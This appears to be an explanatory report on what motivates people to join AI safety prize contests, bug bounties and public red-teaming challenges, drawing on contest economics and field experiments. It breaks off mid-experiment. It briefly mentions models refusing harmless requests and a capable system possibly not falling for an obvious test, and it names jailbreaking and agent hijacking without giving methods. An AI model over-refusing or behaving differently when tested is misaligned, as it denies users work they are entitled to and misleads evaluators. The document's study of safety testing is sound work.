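# What Motivates People to Enter AI Safety Prize Contests and Public Red-Teaming Challenges

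## The contests and the rewards they offer

Companies, charities and government bodies use AI safety prize contests and public red-teaming challenges to get research or testing from people they do not employ. In a prize contest, entrants do the work first and the organisers pay only those whose work they judge best. In a red-teaming challenge, participants try to make an AI model break its rules during an organised event, so that the developer can record and fix the faults. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, which used it when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found at that year's DEF CON hacker convention that people in AI mostly used the term more narrowly, to mean testing a model by sending it prompts.

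Some of these events pay a great deal and others nothing. In October 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, opened its largest competition yet, in which entrants tried to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as browsing the web). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored prizes of $300,000 (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). Lakera, a Swiss startup, has run a free online game called Gandalf since May 2023. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password, and they win no money. By July 2024 the game had drawn over a million players and more than 40 million prompts and guesses (Lakera, *Gandalf*, 2024).

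So very large numbers of people will attack a model without pay. The $300,000 was not necessarily wasted, though, because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Brainstorm's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026) describes clearing the first level on the first try, and Lakera reports that almost 17 per cent of players reached the last one. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that attacking an agent in Arena, the company's challenge platform, now takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

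### Four formats

The research prize contest is the oldest of the four and the most varied in practice. In 2026 ARC, the Alignment Research Center, ran one with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants had to estimate a neural network's average outputs from its weights and do better than the usual method, which is to run the network on many inputs and average the results. AIcrowd says this matters for safety because bad behaviour may be too rare to turn up in a sample, and a capable system may not fall for an obvious test. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, teams could submit 50 entries a day, and a leaderboard ranked them by error. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total prize pool at over $150,000. Most contests of this kind either score entries automatically or hand them to judges, and ARC did both.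 Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that ARC judged to have most improved understanding of the problem.

Such contests are usually open, and their prizes are often much smaller than ARC's. AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* offered $10,000 across two tracks to researchers, practitioners and innovators. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026), a weekend event in December that anyone could join free, offered $8,000 in cash. Losing entrants cover their own costs, which attracts funders. In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD (2026), argues that paying afterwards means paying only for work that turned out to be valuable, though he concedes that some able people will be too poor or too cautious to work on those terms. A few organisers combine guaranteed funding with a conditional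 prize. The *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*, from Schmidt Sciences and two partners, promised selected teams a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 in computing, then another $15,000 if the finished dataset met agreed specifications.

Organisers differ in what they make public. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which covers AI evaluation in general rather than safety specifically, requires its top ten teams to release their code under an open licence to appear in the final ranking.

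A timed red-teaming challenge runs for days or weeks, and anyone who registers can normally take part. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and three AI companies sponsored one on Gray Swan's platform in March and April 2025, and its rules are worth taking apart because a single headline sum, $171,800, concealed several quite different offers. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the money as follows:

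- $86,000 went to the people highest on leaderboards of successful breaks, some weekly and some overall.
- $45,000 was for sharing out across all successful breaks, so that 3,000 breaks against a $15,000 pool would earn $5 each.
- $25,800 rewarded speed: $300 to the first person to break a given model on every target in a weekly wave.
- $10,000 was for finding cases where a model refused a harmless request.
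- $5,000 was for newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to score a break.

Only the leaderboard money is a prize in the usual sense. The $45,000 is more like piecework, and the newcomer money is close to a sign-up bonus. People with no hope of placing in the top hundred still had a reason to try, although Gray Swan paid participants only once their winnings reached $100. It also told them to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the event. Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, has hosted a challenge with a larger fund. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI put up $500,000 for it in August 2025 and that it was open to researchers, developers and hobbyists.

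Organisers follow no common rule on publishing what participants find. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly run by AI companies and not all open to the public, and could find published examples of specific harmful behaviour for only three.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a fault, usually more for a more serious one. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across a wide range of questions. Participants must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say publicly that they take part, but they need permission to describe what they found. OpenAI raised the reward in a similar private programme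 from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

Some programmes called bounties don't fit the definition. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its $25,000 only to the first person to succeed in full, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion. This made it a race, in which the second person to succeed might have earned little or nothing for the same work. Some bounties are also public, including the broader safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, though it excludes jailbreaks.

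Unpaid games are the easiest contests to enter. Players need only a browser and a few spare minutes, and they don't have to apply. The operator keeps the data, though some operators share it. *Tensor Trust*, an online game in which players write both attacks and defences, published over 563,000 of their attacks and 118,000 of their defences for other researchers to use.

### Six motives, and features that serve several of them

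Six motives recur in the evidence. The simplest is money. The second is recognition, such as a named award, a leaderboard place, public credit or co-authorship. The third is signalling, which means taking part to show an ability that employers, funders or peers cannot easily observe. The fourth is curiosity and fun, and the fifth is concern about harm, the wish to make AI systems less dangerous. The sixth is access, either to models or to people. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered participants early use of an unreleased safety system alongside rewards of up to $25,000. Apart Research offers its winners introductions to mentors and a faster route into its fellowship.

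Psychologists and economists often sort motives more coarsely. They define intrinsic motivation as doing something for its own interest, enjoyment or felt importance and not for a separate reward. This covers both curiosity and most of what people mean by concern about harm. If a study reports strong "intrinsic" motives, its participants may have been having fun or may have been worried about catastrophe, and the difference matters a great deal to an organiser deciding what to offer.

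A single feature of a contest can also appeal to more than one motive, and leaderboards are the clearest example. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a series of weekly practice challenges, awards points, streaks and a global rank, which are forms of recognition among fellow red-teamers. Gray Swan also presents the resulting public profile as a "verified track record" that gets people hired, which makes the same rank a signal to employers. A pseudonym is enough for standing within the community, but an employer has to be able to connect the rank to a person. OpenAI lets people who report security flaws choose to be credited by name or by alias, and their choice is a small clue to whether they care about reaching employers or about standing in the community.

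Chris Leong, commenting on OscarD's post, observes that money can help bootstrap prestige, so a large prize may also attract people who mainly want to be known for winning it. The 2025 challenge offered $171,800, and Gray Swan also promised the ten people with the most breaks fast-tracked job interviews at the company and at AISI. A rise in entries after such an announcement could come from the cash, the interviews or the publicity.

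A person's motives can also change over time. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who began breaking models on Gray Swan's platform because he found it funny to watch them fail. In nearly a year he attempted more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or under $10 a challenge. He also came to think the testing mattered because people were using the technology to do harm. This is a single case chosen by a journalist, but Bettridge would probably have given different reasons in a survey at the start of that year than at the end.

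### Four outcomes that "participation" runs together

Organisers who report high participation may mean the number of entrants, the hours they spent, the number of submissions or the quality of the best submission. A reward that raises one of these may have no effect on another.

In a 2024 academic contest, teams wrote defences to protect a secret held by a language model, then attacked one another's defences. The best three teams on each side won cash and a travel grant. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) reports that 163 teams registered, but only 39 submitted a defence and 35 broke at least one. Attackers opened 137,063 separate chats, but the rules favoured whoever extracted the most secrets in the fewest attempts, so a high count of attempts could be a sign of weak attacks. None of these figures measures the hours teams spent.

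Headcounts for a platform also need care. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) described its Arena community as more than 23,000 red-teamers. Two months earlier Kahn had given about 15,000, counted by participation in a chat channel. Far fewer people enter any one event. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports 464 red-teamers and over 272,000 attacks for one competition, or nearly 590 attacks each. For the 2025 challenge, Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, reports nearly 2,000 participants, 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, or roughly 29 attempts per success.

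Which outcome matters depends on the organiser's goal. The sponsor of a research prize may need only one excellent entry. A developer testing a model wants to find many different faults, including dull ones, so many average entrants might be more useful than one exceptional one.

### What a reward changes

Even a good count of the right outcome overstates what a contest achieved if the work would have happened anyway. Suppose a prize brings in 40 papers, 30 of which would have been written that year anyway. The other ten are the counterfactual effort, meaning work that would not have been done without the contest. OscarD grants that a prize need not have caused the work that wins it, and also worries that a prize can pull people away from something more important. If four of those ten papers replaced other safety research, the field gained less than ten papers' worth of work.

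A selection effect is a change in results caused by who enters rather than by how hard each entrant works. Suppose ten entrants in a contest average 50 points. The organiser then doubles the prize, and the same ten average 50 again, but ten professionals join and average 70. The overall average rises to 60 even though nobody tried harder. People leaving can also change the results. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to test frontier models as the work has become more technical, so a comparison between the Arena's first competition in 2024 and a recent one would partly reflect who was left.

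Economists measure how strongly people respond to money by elasticity, the percentage change in output or effort for a 1 per cent change in reward. When the elasticity is constant, multiplying the reward by some factor multiplies output by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity. With an illustrative elasticity of 0.2, tripling the reward would raise output by about 25 per cent, because 3 to the power 0.2 is about 1.25. If total spending also tripled, each unit of output would cost about 2.4 times as much as before. Doubling output would take a reward 32 times as large, because 32 to the power 0.2 is 2.

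An elasticity describes one outcome, so an elasticity of 0.2 for the number of submissions can't be used to infer the effect on the best submission. It also doesn't separate the effect of more people entering from that of each person doing more. The number of submissions is the number of entrants times the submissions per entrant, so its elasticity is the sum of theirs. An elasticity of 0.2 might combine 0.15 from extra entrants and 0.05 from extra submissions per entrant. Even the 0.05 could be a selection effect if the new entrants are keener than the others.

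The table sets the four formats against the rewards that organisers control. Concern about harm has no column, since people bring it with them.

| Format | Money | Recognition and signals | Access | Interest of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research prize contest | For the best entries, after judging | Rankings, named awards, sometimes co-authorship | Mentors, interviews, computing credits | An open research problem |
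| Timed red-teaming challenge | For top places; sometimes also per break or for speed | Public leaderboard, fast-tracked interviews | Models under test, expert judges | Puzzles with instant feedback |
| Bug bounty | Per valid report; sometimes only for the first full success | Public credit in some programmes, very little under a non-disclosure agreement | Free or early use of models | A narrow and difficult target |
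| Unpaid game | None | Level reached or rank in the game | None beyond the game | Probably the main draw |

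## What economic theory predicts about prizes, status and signals

The economic theory of contests grew out of work on lobbying and other attempts to win favours from governments. Gordon Tullock published two of the founding papers, in 1967 and 1980, and other economists have since applied his approach to lawsuits, wars, patent races and bids to host the Olympic Games. Hardly any of this work was about AI safety, so most of what the theory implies about a safety prize rests on analogy. The analogy is useful because an organiser has to decide how much to offer, whether to split the prize and how many people to let in, and contest models give definite answers to all three questions. Explaining status and the side effects of payment requires other theories, which economists developed for open-source software and for charity.

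### One prize and identical entrants

A Tullock contest works like a raffle in which people buy tickets with effort. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes the simplest version, in which n identical entrants compete for one prize worth V. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. The model measures effort in money, based on what entrants' time is worth to them. Entrants bear this cost whether or not they win, and each tries to maximize their expected winnings minus it.

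Call one entrant's effort x and everyone else's combined effort S. The entrant expects to gain

V · x/(x + S) − x

Another dollar of effort is worth making as long as it adds more than a dollar to expected winnings. It adds V · S/(x + S)², so the entrant stops at the point where

V · S/(x + S)² = 1

Identical entrants all choose the same x, which makes S equal to (n − 1)x and total effort equal to nx. Substituting these gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

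x = (n − 1)V/n²

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no entrant could do better by changing their own effort while the others kept theirs the same.

If a $20,000 prize attracts 10 entrants, each puts in 9 × 20,000/100, or $1,800 of effort, for a total of $18,000. With 40 entrants, each puts in about $488, for a total of $19,500. Quadrupling the field therefore cuts each person's effort by almost three-quarters but raises the total by only about 8 per cent. Each entrant's expected winnings minus effort, V/n², fall from $200 to $12.50.

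Those thin margins limit how many people enter. Suppose reading the rules and registering takes $50 worth of someone's time. People keep entering until each entrant's expected profit from competing, V/n², falls to $50. For a $20,000 prize, that happens at 20 entrants, each putting in $950 of effort. If the organiser raises the prize to $80,000, the field grows to 40 and each entrant puts in $1,950. Total effort rises from $19,000 to $78,000, so its elasticity with respect to the prize is about 1. Extra entrants and extra effort per person contribute about equally to the increase.

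That strong response depends on assuming that an entrant's hundredth hour is no more burdensome than their first. If the burden instead rises with the square of effort, so that doubling effort quadruples the burden, then doubling the prize for a fixed number of entrants raises each person's effort by only about 41 per cent, an elasticity of 0.5. For rising burden alone to produce an elasticity as low as 0.2, it would have to rise with the fifth power of effort. A very weak response to cash in a real contest would therefore suggest that cash was a small part of what people were competing for.

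The basic model assumes that entrants are equally able, indifferent to risk and interested only in the prize. Real entrants differ in ability, and *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) notes that little is known about such cases when effort also brings increasing returns, including whether an equilibrium exists in general. People who dislike risk may stay out if losing means $1,800 of unpaid time, which is the worry OscarD raised about prizes.

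Other motives are easier to add to the model, at least if they work independently of the money. Suppose entrants get 50 cents' worth of enjoyment from every dollar's worth of time they put in. The net cost of effort halves, so effort doubles, and ten people competing for $20,000 together put in $36,000 worth of time. Prestige works more like an addition to the prize. If winning brings an entrant standing worth $30,000, doubling the cash from $20,000 to $40,000 raises the full reward by only 40 per cent. Entrants should therefore respond less to extra cash in a prestigious contest than in an obscure one.

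Entrants may also spend more than the prize is worth because they overrate their chances, so overspending alone doesn't show that they enjoy competing. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, find that total spending can exceed the value of the prize solely because entrants overestimate how much their effort affects the outcome. In their model, more overconfidence always attracts more entrants, but it makes them work harder only when it is low relative to the number of players. Above that level, more overconfidence makes them work less.

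### Unequal ability and the division of the purse

The oldest question in the theory is how to divide a prize fund. In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between first and second place, and proposed a ratio of three to one. He never said what the organiser was trying to achieve, so his answer is hard to assess.

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) models a contest whose organiser wants the most total effort from entrants of unequal ability. Abler entrants find the same amount of effort less burdensome. Each entrant knows their own ability but not anyone else's. The entrant who makes the most effort is certain to win, whereas luck plays a part in Tullock's model.

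Moldovanu and Sela (2001) found that the best way to divide a prize fund depends on whether each extra unit of effort demands a bigger sacrifice than the last. If it doesn't, the organiser should put the whole fund into a single first prize. If it does, several prizes may be better. This is probably the situation of most people who enter contests in their spare time, since the first few hours replace television and later ones replace sleep or paid work.

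Adding a dollar to first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the ablest entrants. Adding it to second prize encourages entrants of middling and low ability, who are more likely to come second than first, but it also makes the ablest ease off because they lose less by missing first place. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, the effort lost from the ablest always exceeds the effort gained from the others, whatever the mix of abilities. If effort gets steeply harder, the strongest entrants are already working at a level where doing more is difficult, and the same encouragement gets much more extra work from the others.

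Moldovanu and Sela work through an example with three contestants. Each contestant's cost rises with the square of their effort, and the ablest could have half the costs of the weakest. The best split is about 63 per cent for first place and 37 per cent for second, or $12,600 and $7,400 from a fund of $20,000. They also mention that the economist Avinash Dixit used to offer $20 to the student who kept clapping longest at the end of his game theory course. They tried this themselves, report that the pain rises steeply, and recommend offering several prizes.

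They assumed that contestants are indifferent to risk, but expected that enough risk aversion would also favour several prizes. Olszewski and Siegel (2017), in *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, reach a similar conclusion for large contests. When contestants are risk-averse, which they regard as the typical case, the organiser does best with many prizes that gradually decrease in value down the ranking.

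*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that when contestants choose how risky an entry to submit as well as how hard to work, a single prize is best for a wide range of effort costs, including many that rise steeply. Research contests often allow this choice, since entrants can refine a known method or try a riskier new one. A red-teaming challenge with hundreds of small targets may give them less scope to stake everything on one idea. The case for a single large prize therefore looks stronger for research than for red-teaming, but this is an inference from the models, and nobody has tested it on safety contests.

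The best contest structure can also depend on the organiser's goal. Moldovanu and Sela (2004), in *Contest Architecture*, compare one large contest with a scheme in which entrants compete in groups and the group winners then compete with each other. When the cost of effort is constant, one large contest produces the most total effort. If the organiser cares only about the highest individual effort, and there are enough entrants, splitting them into two divisions is better.

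### Why a crowd can help when only the best entry counts

In the Tullock example, 30 more entrants added only $1,500 of work. Results like this led several economists to recommend small research tournaments, with just two competitors in some models. Two people competing for $20,000 would each put in $5,000 of work.

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, agree that each entrant tries less as the field grows, but argue that this doesn't matter much for many contests. A sales manager running a contest wants good results from the whole team, whereas a research department can put up with a hundred useless ideas to get one outstanding one. More entrants mean more varied attempts, so the best is likely to be better even if the typical attempt is worse.

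A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. If ten people enter and each has a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Now suppose 40 people enter and effort per person drops from $1,800 to $488, making the average entry much worse. If each person's chance falls in proportion to effort, to about 1.35 per cent, the chance of at least one breakthrough is about 42 per cent, slightly better for the organiser. If the first hours of work are the most productive, each person's chance might fall only to 2.5 per cent, which raises the chance of at least one breakthrough to about 64 per cent.

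Terwiesch and Xu separate three kinds of problem:

- In trial-and-error problems, entrants test many candidates and submit the best. Their chance of winning is their share of all the trials, so the Tullock formula applies exactly. Each person runs fewer trials in a bigger field, but the total rises.
- Ideation problems have no clear specification, and entrants must guess what the judges will like. More entries mean a better chance that one of them suits.
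- Expertise problems reward what people already know. A larger field is more likely to include a real expert, but effort per person falls fastest here, so open entry pays only if the gain from variety is large enough relative to the gain from effort.

Open entry is always best for trial-and-error and ideation problems if only the best entry matters, but it isn't the best policy for any of the three problem types if the organiser cares about average quality. Terwiesch and Xu suggest that where open entry is best, organisers may gain by covering part of the entrants' fixed costs, which is one reason to give entrants computing credits.

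An essay contest on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, looks most like ideation. ARC's estimation contest, with its automatic scores and 50 submissions a day, involves more trial and error. The model doesn't account for the time it takes to judge entries in either contest. Scoring another thousand submissions by computer takes little extra work, but reading 400 essays to find one good one might take weeks of work from the researchers the prize is meant to help.

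Red-teaming fits contest models less well, because the developer wants many different faults and a second report of the same fault is worth little. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* adapts the Tullock formula to bug bounties on ordinary software. In its model, the company also searches for the fault and pays only the first outsider to report it, nobody may find the fault, and hackers can profit by exploiting it instead of reporting it. Under these assumptions, more participants can make a bounty less attractive to the company, and in some conditions the company should lower its reward as participation grows. These results may not apply to jailbreaks, because someone who finds one may gain little by exploiting it and more by publishing it.

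### Showing ability to an audience

Few entrants win cash prizes, but a good performance can help someone's career even if they win nothing. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why programmers write software that other people can use for free. Programmers may benefit immediately, by fixing a fault that bothers them at work or doing something more fun than their job. They may also benefit later, through job offers, access to investors or the respect of fellow programmers. Lerner and Tirole treat the career benefits and the respect as one signalling incentive, because both come from displaying talent. They accept that the audience for each is slightly different.

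They expect this incentive to be stronger when the relevant audience can see the performance, when effort strongly affects it, and when the performance reveals a lot about talent. Open-source software fits these conditions well. Outsiders can read the code and judge whether the problem was hard and the solution clever, which they can't do with a company's private code. Apache, a widely used web server, credits every contributor on its website, including people who only report a fault.

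An alignment essay reveals talent well. A reader can see how the writer reasons and whether they noticed the obvious objections, much as a programmer can judge another's skill by reading their code. A losing essay can still signal talent if the writer is free to publish it. The link between effort and result is weaker, because entrants don't know the judges' tastes and a careful essay may lose to one that happens to suit them. Visibility depends on the organiser. If it announces the winners but doesn't publish the other entries, most writers get no audience unless they find one themselves.

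A leaderboard rank is easier for an employer to see and quicker to read. Participants usually learn within seconds whether an attempt worked, so they can see how their effort affects their score. But if anyone can climb by making thousands of attempts, a high rank may reflect free time more than skill. The academic contest in 2024 addressed this by favouring teams that needed the fewest attempts. Gray Swan's 2025 rule that participants keep their attacks private for 30 days also limited the signal, because during that time an employer could see the rank but not the work behind it.

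Lerner and Tirole also expect unglamorous work, such as technical support or making software easy to use, to be a weak signal of ability. AI safety has plenty of similar work, such as repeating someone else's experiment or checking whether a model refuses harmless requests. Gray Swan's separate $10,000 for finding harmless requests that a model refused might have helped to make up for the weak signal.

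Spiegel (2009), in *The incentive to participate in open source projects*, modeled the argument formally and found the three conditions less dependable than they seem. In his model, employers see only whether someone has had a visible success, not their effort or talent, and set wages based on what that success implies.

Suppose a fifth of entrants are talented. If they work hard, 60 per cent of them have a visible success, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. An employer should then put an entrant's chance of being talented at 60 per cent if they succeed and 10 per cent if they don't. If a talented employee is worth $100,000 a year more than an untalented one, success raises the annual wage offer by $50,000. A talented entrant who doesn't work hard succeeds no more often than everyone else, so hard work raises their chance of success by 50 percentage points and their expected annual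 pay by half of the $50,000, or $25,000. By comparison, an entrant's expected share of a $20,000 prize in a field of ten is $2,000.

The same entrants might also make no effort. If employers expect talented people not to try, they treat success as luck and pay no more for it, which leaves talented people no reason to try. Spiegel shows that this outcome is always possible. Even when talented people do try, making success more visible or more responsive to effort may raise or lower their effort, partly because a little effort might then be enough to stand out. A new leaderboard may therefore fail to motivate anyone until some employer has hired from it. The job interviews that Gray Swan promised its top ten in 2025 could have helped create an expectation that success would lead to jobs.

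Some evidence suggests that such signals can raise earnings. Spiegel cites Hann and colleagues, who found that higher rank in the Apache community was associated with wages 13 to 27 per cent higher, although abler programmers would probably have earned more anyway. He also describes a model by Blatter and Niedermayer in which talented programmers may prefer unpaid public work to a paid job where only the employer sees how well they perform, because a public record helps them bargain with other employers. A bug bounty under a non-disclosure agreement is closer to the paid job, since the company learns what the participant can do and other employers learn much less.

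### When payment changes what taking part means

In the Tullock model, enjoyment or prestige can only add to the effect of cash. Some evidence from settings other than contests suggests that cash can also weaken other motives, an effect called crowding out. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, Bénabou and Tirole (2006) try to explain this effect and why people contribute more when others are watching.

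In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, people differ in how much they care about others and about money, and they want to look generous, to other people or to themselves. Someone who does a good deed unpaid gives clear evidence of caring. Once there is a reward, observers can't tell whether the person came for the cause or for the money. In their theory, this doubt can weaken the reward's effect, or even reverse it so that fewer people take part than before.

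Suppose someone tests models without pay and values the good opinion this earns them at $400. The organiser then starts paying $150, which attracts people who are there only for the money. Observers now see at most an even chance that any given tester cares about safety, and the value of the good opinion falls to $200. The original volunteer has gained $150 but lost $200, and might leave. In this example, the organiser would have done better to pay nothing or to pay $500, which would have kept the volunteer even if the good opinion had become worthless.

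Recognition has the same problem in Bénabou and Tirole's theory, which covers rewards to a person's image as well as material ones. A prominent award for concern about AI risk could make its winners look keen on attention. In their 2005 working paper, Bénabou and Tirole also consider how much a sponsor should publicise people's behaviour and how confidential it should keep the incentives.

It's unclear how far this applies to prize contests. Most entrants win nothing, so observers are unlikely to think that someone who spent a month on a losing essay did it for easy money. The effect also depends on the audience. Winning $20,000 may make other safety researchers less sure of someone's commitment but make an employer more confident in their ability. Payment should therefore discourage participants who want to look concerned about safety much more than those who want to look skilled.

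A prize can also strengthen other motives. When an informed sponsor funds a prize for a neglected problem, researchers may reasonably infer that the problem matters and can be solved, and they may expect others to start paying attention to it. Lerner and Tirole point out that people can join a project or stay away from it because they expect others to do the same. Working in a popular area guarantees an audience, which makes good work more rewarding. They compare this with academic fads, which can motivate researchers but can also draw them away from equally interesting fields. Newcomers to a fashionable problem tend to be young, because older researchers have already invested in established fields.

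The theory is most speculative about prizes that advertise a problem, because neither Lerner and Tirole nor Bénabou and Tirole were writing about them. Moldovanu and Sela observe that many technology prizes aim to increase activity in a field, and that sponsors offered more than 50 major aviation prizes between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1929. Aviation grew quickly in those years, but it might have done so without the prizes. A small prize could instead reduce activity if researchers take it as a sign that the sponsor doesn't care much about the problem.

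### Predictions that evidence could contradict

These theories make predictions that experiments and the records of real contests can test:

- A larger prize raises both the number of entrants and the effort each one makes. If an organiser raises the prize under unchanged rules and gets more entrants who work no harder, the basic model is wrong about effort.
- As a field grows, each person works less and total effort rises slightly. People who try as hard against 39 rivals as against nine are probably not there mainly for the prize.
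- Moving money from first place to lower places makes the strongest entrants work less and the middling ones work more. Moldovanu and Sela's explanation fails if the strongest don't ease off, even if total effort rises.
- Opening a contest to everyone improves the best entry and lowers the average. A much larger field that repeatedly produces no better winner would count against this.
- Publishing results under real names draws more extra effort from people without an established reputation than from people who already have one. Signalling to employers can't be the main motive if both groups respond equally, or if participants work just as hard when no employer will ever see the result.
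- A small payment drives away some people who would have taken part unpaid, and drives away more of them when others can see that they are paid. If the loss is just as large in private, concern for reputation isn't the cause, though concern for self-respect still could be.
- A prize that marks a problem as important increases work on it among people who never enter, and some of that work continues after the deadline. If activity falls back to its old level once the money has gone, the prize bought entries and did not change what researchers thought was worth studying.

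## Experiments on prize size, prize division and recognition

Records of ordinary contests are a poor guide to the effect of a bigger prize, because organisers tend to pay more for harder problems. *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work on Taskcn, a Chinese website where customers post small jobs and pay for the best submission. That work found only a weak correlation between the size of a reward and the number of submissions. It also found that better-paid tasks demanded more skill, so difficulty may have put off entrants whom the money would otherwise have attracted.

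An experimenter can separate the effect of the reward from the effect of task difficulty by setting the reward at random, so that hard and easy tasks are about equally common at each reward level. Economists have run such experiments with translation jobs, a programming contest, a corporate hackathon, Wikipedia and a medical centre's call for ideas, but none involved AI safety. How well each experiment applies to a safety contest depends on how long the task took, how much skill it needed and how the organisers judged the results.

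### Tripling the reward on Taskcn

In June 2009 Liu and colleagues posted 148 tasks on Taskcn, each open for seven days with a single winner. They asked for translations of personal statements and company introductions from Chinese into English in 120 tasks. The other 28 were short programming problems, such as writing a function that rates the strength of a password. They randomly set each reward at 100 yuan (about $15, the median for such tasks on the site) or 300 yuan (about $44). They also planted a strong early entry in 80 of the translation tasks.

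The table gives the average number of submissions per task. Valid submissions exclude machine translations, copies of earlier entries and incomplete programs.

| Task | Submissions counted | 100 yuan | 300 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, no planted entry | All | 27 | 35 |
| Translation, no planted entry | Valid | 4 | 6 |
| Translation, planted entry | All | 25 | 35 |
| Translation, planted entry | Valid | 3 | 6 |
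| Programming | All | 4 | 6 |
| Programming | Valid | 3 | 5 |

When no entry was planted, the number of translations rose with the prize at an elasticity of about 0.2, and the number of valid translations at nearer 0.4. Both figures are rough because they come from averages given in whole numbers. The Tullock model with a fixed cost of entry implies an elasticity of 0.5, since quadrupling the prize doubles the number of entrants. Translators who submitted valid work therefore responded to money not much less than the model predicts.

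Most of the extra entries were useless, though. After allowing for difficulty and posting date, Liu and colleagues estimate that the higher reward added about ten translations per task, seven of them invalid. Machine translation took almost no effort even in 2009, so people had reason to submit one for a tiny chance of winning. Essay contests have a similar problem if people can enter text from a language model, and judges will probably take longer to spot an empty argument than a bilingual student takes to spot a machine translation.

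The valid translations did get better. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study scored them from 1 to 7, and the average was 0.33 points higher at 300 yuan. The best translations improved by a similar amount, but the evidence for that is weaker. Programs showed no clear improvement, perhaps because there were so few tasks.

Liu and colleagues then examined whether higher rewards made people work harder or attracted better translators. About 43 per cent of those who submitted a valid translation took part in more than one task, so the researchers could compare the same person's work at different rewards. They found no difference in quality. The improvement was a selection effect, in which better translators chose the better-paid tasks.

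This result is hard to reconcile with the basic model. In a Tullock contest, going from four people competing for 100 yuan to six competing for 300 should raise each person's effort from about 19 yuan's worth to about 42. Perhaps the translators did work longer for the higher reward, but the researchers measured quality, not hours, and a careful translation can improve only so far. Research leaves more room for improvement, so a larger safety prize might still raise effort.

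The selection effect may be smaller for someone funding a whole field. Both rewards were offered at the same time, on a site where users could choose from dozens or hundreds of open tasks. The 300-yuan tasks may have drawn some of their good translators away from the 100-yuan tasks. If so, tripling every reward on the site would have improved quality by less. Few people can do good AI safety research, and a large prize may draw them away from another safety contest or from safety work they were already doing.

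### What a strong early entry did

On Taskcn, people could read earlier submissions unless the submitter had protected them, and only 8 per cent of translations were protected. Liu and colleagues used this to test the effect of a strong rival. They posed as an ordinary user and submitted an excellent translation soon after the task opened, expecting it to put off people who couldn't match it.

With the planted entry present, good translators stayed away, while machine translations kept arriving at about the same rate. Valid translations scored 0.62 points lower on average, a loss nearly twice as large as the gain from tripling the reward. People who entered tasks with and without the planted entry also did worse work when it was present. The results did not detectably differ between planted entries from accounts with previous wins and those from apparent beginners. Invalid submissions got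 slightly better, probably because some people copied from the planted entry.

A public leaderboard could discourage strong entrants in the same way, but the effect may be smaller. Leaderboards such as the one in ARC's estimation contest rank entrants by score, so rivals can see how well someone has done but not necessarily how they did it. In research, an early high score can also encourage others by showing that the problem is tractable, whereas an excellent translation leaves little for anyone else to improve.

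In a red-teaming challenge, how much one person's early success discourages the others should depend on what the organiser pays for. The others lose little when there are hundreds of breaks to find and money for each. But when only the first to succeed gets paid, as in OpenAI's biology bounty of April 2026, people who learn that someone is close to a full success have good reason to stop.

### Cash and competition once people have entered

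Liu and colleagues let people see the reward before they decided whether to enter. Boudreau and Lakhani (2012), in *The Confederacy of Heterogeneous Software Organizations and Heterogeneous Developers*, did not, which let them measure effort separately from entry. They ran a ten-day contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write software for clients. NASA needed an algorithm to choose the contents of a spaceflight medical kit, which had to be light and small but still keep the risk of a medical evacuation low.

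Boudreau and Lakhani put 1,040 participants in online "rooms" of 20 and randomly gave a $1,000 prize fund to each of the rooms containing about 44 per cent of them. Participants didn't know in advance whether they would compete for cash within their room. In rooms where people competed individually, the fund went to the top five, with $500 for first place and $75 for fifth.

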